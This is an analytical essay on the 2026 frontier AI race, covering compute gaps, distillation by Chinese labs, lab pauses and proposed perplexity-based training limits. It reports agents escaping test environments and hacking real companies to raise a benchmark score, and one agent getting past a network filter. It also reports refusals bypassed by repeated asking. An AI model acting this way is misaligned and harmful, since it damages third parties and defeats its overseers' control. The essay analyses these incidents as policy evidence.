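The main obstacle to catching up is a lack of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) did together. A lab with less compute can find better methods, copy other labs' methods or train on other labs' models. Only finding better methods could take it past the frontier, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a lab with less compute to find them faster, since most of labs' compute goes into experiments.

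Part of Epoch AI's argument would fail during a pause. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that could copy a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would advance in that time. If the leader had paused, a rival could catch up by copying, but copying alone would not put it ahead.

Export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy, and domestic substitutes are still behind. Huawei's custom network for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, although the gap is shrinking. Chinese labs have made up some of the shortage by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Commerce Department has recently tightened its rules on such rentals, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI has delayed its releases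 as a result.

Newcomers outside China can buy the chips but have to pay more for them. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) calculates that a company buying its chips in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much to run AI, per unit of memory traffic, as one that has already recovered the cost of its chips. The ratio falls to 1.9 in 2027 and then rises again. Electricity is short at nearly every site, and Nvidia's newest generation moves about 2.2 times as much data per watt as chips from a few years ago, so a developer with older chips gets less from the same supply. Matsuoka already counts xAI among the "former AI labs" that rent out their capacity. xAI has leased an entire data centre, with more than 200,000 chips, to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month.

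Revenue is also a constraint. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

### What helps them along

Matsuoka puts the cost of training a frontier model at about $1.5 billion in 2026 and expects it to reach $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. Over the same period, he expects the cost of matching the previous frontier to fall from tens of millions of dollars towards $5 million, because a developer can start from published weights and train on the answers of better models. However, Matsuoka assumes that the compute in a frontier model keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the leaders slowed down, the cost of matching them would rise more slowly, and after a long enough pause, new developers could match today's frontier as cheaply as they could match the previous one.

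Distillation has many legitimate uses, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is over companies that break a competitor's terms by distilling its model. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges for this purpose. Hindustan Times reports that by September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months.

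The effect of distillation is harder to establish than its scale. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent by training it on 800,000 examples from its own best model, but one test is weak evidence of general ability. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. IFP's estimate of a 6.5-month gain implies a similar saving, about fourfold, because a 16-fold compute advantage corresponds to 13 months and a fourfold one to half that. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more doubtful. It finds the likely impact of the campaigns that Anthropic described very mixed, and notes that nobody knows how much other use went untracked.

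American labs are now trying to cut off this help. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data, but it expects them to find ways around the new safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude and sometimes also sells its customers' prompts and the answers they receive. Hiding the reasoning protects programming skill less, because the model's actions stay visible and a follower can check the code by running it. Chinese labs seem to have borrowed most in programming, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

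### Passing the leader and reaching a dangerous level

A developer that never overtakes anyone can still reach a dangerous capability. Suppose the leaders are three months from this capability today, and the Chinese labs are 6.5 months behind them. If nobody slows down, the leaders reach it in month 3 and the followers in month 9.5. If the leaders stop permanently today, the followers get there first, between month 9.5 and month 16, depending on how much they can still copy. If the leaders pause for six months and then resume at full speed, they get there in month 9, just before the followers' earliest date.

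A permanent stop therefore postpones the danger by 6.5 to 13 months but lets another developer reach the dangerous capability first. A pause shorter than the lead gives safety research six more months and keeps the leader ahead. The followers still reach that capability in both cases. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leader's capability adds to the danger, which does not fit a capability that does harm at a fixed level, whoever has it.

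Open weights make this worse, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can strip out its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model as good as Mythos within months.

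So the claim that entrants do not set the pace is right about who will have the strongest model, at least while compute remains so unequal. But the leaders alone can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. If a coalition of cautious labs stops at some level of capability, the benefit of stopping shrinks once followers reach that level.

### Whether the followers ignore the risk

Some developers behind the frontier have made the same formal safety commitments as the leading labs, although people often assume they care less about catastrophe. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and Zhipu AI all promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits set in advance. DeepSeek did not sign.

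Independent ratings show a clearer difference. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, graded eight developers in December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the highest grades, though none got above a C+. xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got grades in the D range. These grades are a year old, and they depend on disclosure as well as caution, so a developer that publishes little scores badly whatever it does in private.

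Public statements are a weak guide to how much developers worry about risk. WKAR lists Musk among the company heads who say they support a slowdown, but a company that trails the leaders gains if they slow down, so it gives up little by supporting one. HeadTopics reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, wants developers to open the most advanced capabilities as widely as possible. This could mean that he sees little danger, or that he thinks the danger is greater when a few companies hold the technology.

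It is also hard to tell from a developer's conduct whether it is indifferent to risk. ChinaTalk sees evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush their models out, and Anthropic complains that Chinese developers release near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. Anthropic is a competitor, but AISI's tests partly support its claim. Still, speed alone cannot show that a follower is indifferent, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model even a firm that fears disaster races when it is behind. It would be much better evidence if a developer published the weights of a model that its own tests had found dangerous.

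Anthropic, one of the cautious labs, has published a scenario for 2028 in which democracies hold a "commanding lead", and it asks for tighter chip controls and action against distillation to achieve this. Amodei presents a large lead as a way to make room for pacing. A Chinese developer cannot distinguish that from an attempt to win, and may respond as it would to a race.

The companies also don't divide neatly over open weights. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 others signed a letter opposing a ban on them, and OpenAI added its name days later. The evidence supports a difference of degree between the leaders and the followers, but it does not justify treating any follower as a developer that would race whatever happened.

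### Measurements that would help

The new barriers to distillation provide a rough test of how much copying helps Chinese labs. If copying saves them about 6.5 months, their lag should grow towards 13 months as the supply of data shrinks. If it saves them little, the lag should hardly change. But the United States restricted chip rental at about the same time, which could also lengthen the lag. Analysts could separate the two effects by comparing skills that are easy to copy, such as programming, with skills that are not, or by comparing labs that lost rented chips with labs that did not.

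Better dates for each lab's progress would help too. OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models has improved over time, and thezvi reports that OpenAI wants other labs to do the same and to use this as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a lab can calculate it long before release. But it covers only the first stage of training. American firms now use more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A lab could therefore report a steady perplexity while advancing quickly through reinforcement learning. Outside evaluators would also have to run private tests on unreleased models and count each developer's compute, including what it rents.

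Even exact figures would not settle how large a lead is enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead before it slowed down, and none had a clear answer. The paused-leader example suggests one way to estimate the lead needed. If the safety work takes nine months, a six-month lead is enough against a rival that falls to half speed, but three months too short against one that stays at full speed.

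## Whether AI labs have answered restraint with restraint

A lead gives cautious labs time to slow down, but each will use that time only if it expects the others to slow down too. According to one popular account, a few safety-minded labs once showed this kind of restraint, holding their models back until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and started the race. For this to count as mutual restraint, each lab must have held back because the others did, and must have given something up by doing so. A lab that withheld a model it had no plans to sell was being careful, but it doesn't meet the second condition.

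### Caution before ChatGPT

OpenAI's April 2018 charter contains the best-known early promise of restraint. It commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they care less about who wins, so a promise like OpenAI's from 2018 should make a race safer. But it doesn't require OpenAI to slow down along the way, and OpenAI itself decides which rivals are safety-conscious. Nobody was close to AGI in 2018, so OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise, whereas keeping it now would mean giving up a large business.

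In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University published their own replica in August, and OpenAI released the full model in November. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 and let only small groups try it. Neither company gave up much revenue by waiting. OpenAI had no product built on GPT-2, and an unreliable chatbot could have damaged the reputation of Google's search business.

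Anthropic's first Claude model is a better candidate. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had begun to deploy Claude now that "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". This restraint depended on what rivals did, and it probably lost Anthropic an early lead in a market that turned out to be enormous. But a lab can't answer restraint it doesn't know about, and Anthropic explained its decision only after the fact.

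All three companies also kept training new models while they held finished ones back, so they were not pacing.

### ChatGPT and its rivals' response

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing it. During that time it released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

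This is consistent with either a trigger strategy, in which one defection sets off permanent racing, or ordinary competition. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how many people would use a chatbot, so labs had little reason to think they were giving up much by not releasing one. Once they knew, they had a much stronger incentive to release, and would have wanted to enter the market whether or not they had been restraining each other. The timing fits both explanations, but only ordinary competition explains why no lab had asked its rivals to hold back or threatened to respond if they didn't.

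The labs had a chance to slow down together in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded xAI that year.

### Safety policies that spread

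Labs copied each other's safety policies much more readily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tied stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities that models might acquire later.

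Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes this kind of copying to a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says he has seen a similar effect from customers and the press.

If he is right, labs adopted safety policies to compete for staff, and they did not need to trust one another or threaten to race. That makes these policies more stable than mutual restraint, since a lab gains by adopting them even if its rivals don't. But competition for staff encourages only policies that help a lab's recruiting more than they set back its other work. A lab that gave up six months of progress might impress recruits and still lose them to a rival with better models.

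Amodei admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the better practices don't justify the faster race, because he considers even the practices at the top "woefully inadequate".

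Labs could also adopt the policies of 2023 and 2024 without changing their plans, because the promises to stop applied to capabilities that no model had at the time.

### Clauses about competitors

As models approached those capabilities, labs added exceptions to their safety policies in case rivals were careless. Anthropic said in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. This is the reasoning of a fatalistic lab, which cares about the risk but thinks its own caution makes little difference.

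OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

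Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now considers its position in the race when deciding whether to pause, and it no longer promises to do so if it lacks a significant lead.

Such clauses can be a credible threat, because a careless rival can see from them that others will not hold back forever. They can also spread carelessness from lab to lab. If one lab drops its safeguards, a second may loosen its own to a level slightly above the first lab's, and a third that never dealt with the first may then respond to the second. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would at least let other labs see the change and dispute it.

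Anthropic's condition is the reverse of the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the model, a leader slows down when its lead is small, because its rival soon catches up and the two can then restrain their pace together. A lab that wants a large lead before it pauses expects its rival to keep racing and plans to use the lead to work on safety.

### The pauses of 2026

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. OpenAI did not show similar restraint. It released GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking skills, in April, while Mythos was still held back.

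Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Tech Trenches dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" also called for joint action, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. By midsummer, two leading labs had said they wanted joint restraint, but neither had offered to restrain itself first.

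Then OpenAI paused its training for another reason. On 21 July it revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced the pause. In August the company said it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

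Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July, when it said its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

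| Pause | What came before it | What rivals did at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Meta released Muse Glimmer and xAI released Grok 4.6 |
| Anthropic, around August | Its models broke into three organisations | OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past a network filter | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
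| Anthropic, November to January | No incident, according to Amodei | Google released Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |

Rivals kept releasing models throughout. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they didn't slow down in return, because a lab usually finishes training a model well before releasing it. Anthropic could have released Opus 5.5 in September and still slowed the training of its next model. Outsiders can see when a model is released, but they mostly rely on the labs to tell them when training starts and stops.

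The first three pauses followed accidents at the lab that paused. They ended or narrowed when that lab decided its own precautions were good enough. Neither company said it was slowing down because the other had.

### Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps. Companies would give evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

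The replies were quick. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, and he pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk also expressed support. Agreeing with the general aim didn't commit them to anything, but OpenAI's pledge was specific enough for others to check whether the company kept it.

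Anthropic has done the most to carry out its side. In October it agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. OpenAI has been slower, or at least more tentative. *AI #197*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's announcement as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". A notice accompanying *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, calls Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI a "pilot towards embedded evaluations". The word "towards" suggests that Apollo does not yet have the employee-like access that Amodei described.

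Even so, one lab moved first and another followed. The move concerns openness more than pace, since an evaluator inside a lab does not slow the lab's training. But the evaluator could give rivals the outside confirmation that Fudenberg and Koh recommend.

METR's first results show the value and limits of such access. In November it reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, said that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own scaling policy. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down, which thezvi complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,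 in which AI systems build their own successors.) Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic was speeding up, but not how long METR expected that to last.

### Publishing the loss curves

The clearest exchange between labs began on 22 November, when Pachocki published the log-perplexity of the company's base models in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Base models have finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning. Lower log-perplexity is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open mathematical problems about 0.76. With natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is like going from guessing among 2.7 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words) to guessing among 2.1.

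Pachocki proposed that labs agree on training limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No lab would train past a limit until people reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects new "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, so that range is an obvious place for a first limit.

Such a limit could apply soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and, after February 2026, by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way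 OpenAI measured loss may explain the curve's shape.

Publishing the figures had a downside, because Pachocki said it gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Two of them responded with their own figures. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, measured on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's permission. thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic would probably have to wait until 14 December to respond, because securities law restricts what a company can say just after it sells shares to the public. But on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saying he was "responding in kind".

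Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said he made his disclosure because the rival had made one. No lab has cited a rival's pause as the reason for its own. The exchange took less than two weeks, and no law or contract required it. But each lab gave up only information, without slowing its progress, and no lab has yet accepted a limit. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it and notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

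Comparing labs is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.80. If the other splits it into 1,250, its average is 0.64, and it appears to have passed a limit of 0.68 that the first has not reached. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead, which would remove this problem.

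Labs could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its score would make it look weaker than it was. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit, but consider it worse than other ways of pacing. It may be most useful for mutual restraint as a warning, because a sudden drop in a rival's loss would show, months before any release, that the rival was speeding up.

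### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it began, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

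Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival three months behind kept its speed, the delay would use up almost half the lead. The actual delay is shorter, because smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports in Chinese.

Anthropic also gave up other things. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It suspended the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable.

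Anthropic's 14-day rule delays its research by much less than 14 days. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, waiting two weeks to use it loses about three days of progress. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, which would lose 12 to 18 days on the same assumption. That wait is several times longer than the one Anthropic imposes on itself. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for such a rule if it wanted everyone to slow down but could slow down only a little on its own without falling too far behind.

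Amodei's goal is narrower than the one he discussed at Davos in January, when he agreed with Hassabis about a pause that every competitor would join. He now calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants it to slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and by that standard a six-week delay matters mostly as a signal.

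Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each successive capability level. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited the September pause as evidence that the company would accept a competitive disadvantage, but they did not announce a new pause. According to UA.News, Amodei wants government agencies with the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI did not specify what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

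Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). One of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic itself released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, in the month when it would otherwise have begun pretraining its next model.

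The labs have made a few joint commitments, but none limits how fast they train. The White House Accord covers internal controls and audits. In early December Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined other technology companies and the American government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also worked with Apollo on its study of how reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour. Rivals can evidently cooperate on a shared danger when doing so does not affect their competitive positions.

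### Reciprocity, accidents or publicity

Tech Trenches, a personal blog, argues that Anthropic's delay was public relations. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Anthropic had also already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and the shares rose that day.

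Some of this evidence counts against the conclusion. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also listed safety measures as a business risk because they could slow Anthropic relative to competitors. The share price is of little use as evidence, since a major stock index added the company on the same day. However, thezvi found a less flattering line in the prospectus: the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers may have written it to protect the company, but it also left investors with no promise to rely on.

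Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, suggests that labs have a financial motive to slow down together. Each new model costs far more than the last, so a joint slowdown could let them show investors an easier route to profit. This would make a slowdown more attractive even if no lab became more afraid of catastrophe.

According to the prospectus, Anthropic had decided on its delay by late October, so it cannot have been responding to OpenAI's November proposals. It could have been responding to OpenAI's September pause, which came a few weeks earlier. But Amodei gave other reasons, and the two labs had seen much of the same evidence about escaping agents and faster research, so they may have acted independently.

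A lab's pause after its own accident does almost nothing to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a lab that reciprocates and one that responds only to its own accidents would each pause 90 percent of the time after a serious breach. An observer who saw the pause couldn't tell which kind of lab it was. Now suppose that a rival pauses and the lab has had no accident. If a reciprocating lab would follow half the time and the other kind only 5 percent of the time, seeing the lab pause once multiplies the odds that it reciprocates by ten. None of the pauses of 2026 clearly fits this second case, though Anthropic's autumn delay comes closest.

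A lab that delayed only for publicity would choose delays that nobody could verify, announce them when investors or legislators were paying attention, and avoid losing sales. Anthropic's hold on general releases is some evidence against that motive, because customers can see what they are not getting. Stronger evidence would come from an evaluator such as METR confirming when Anthropic had planned to start its training run, when the run actually started, and how much compute Anthropic used for other research in between.

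The next training runs should be more informative than the essays. If Anthropic extends its delay past January while Google and OpenAI go ahead without delay, it is probably following its own standard and not copying its rivals. If it starts on time and cites their progress, its restraint depends on theirs. The strongest evidence that one lab's restraint leads to another's would be OpenAI or Google postponing a large run without having had an accident and giving Anthropic's delay as the reason. A lab could also publicly offer to wait a fixed number of weeks if named rivals did the same, although that would be risky under current antitrust law.
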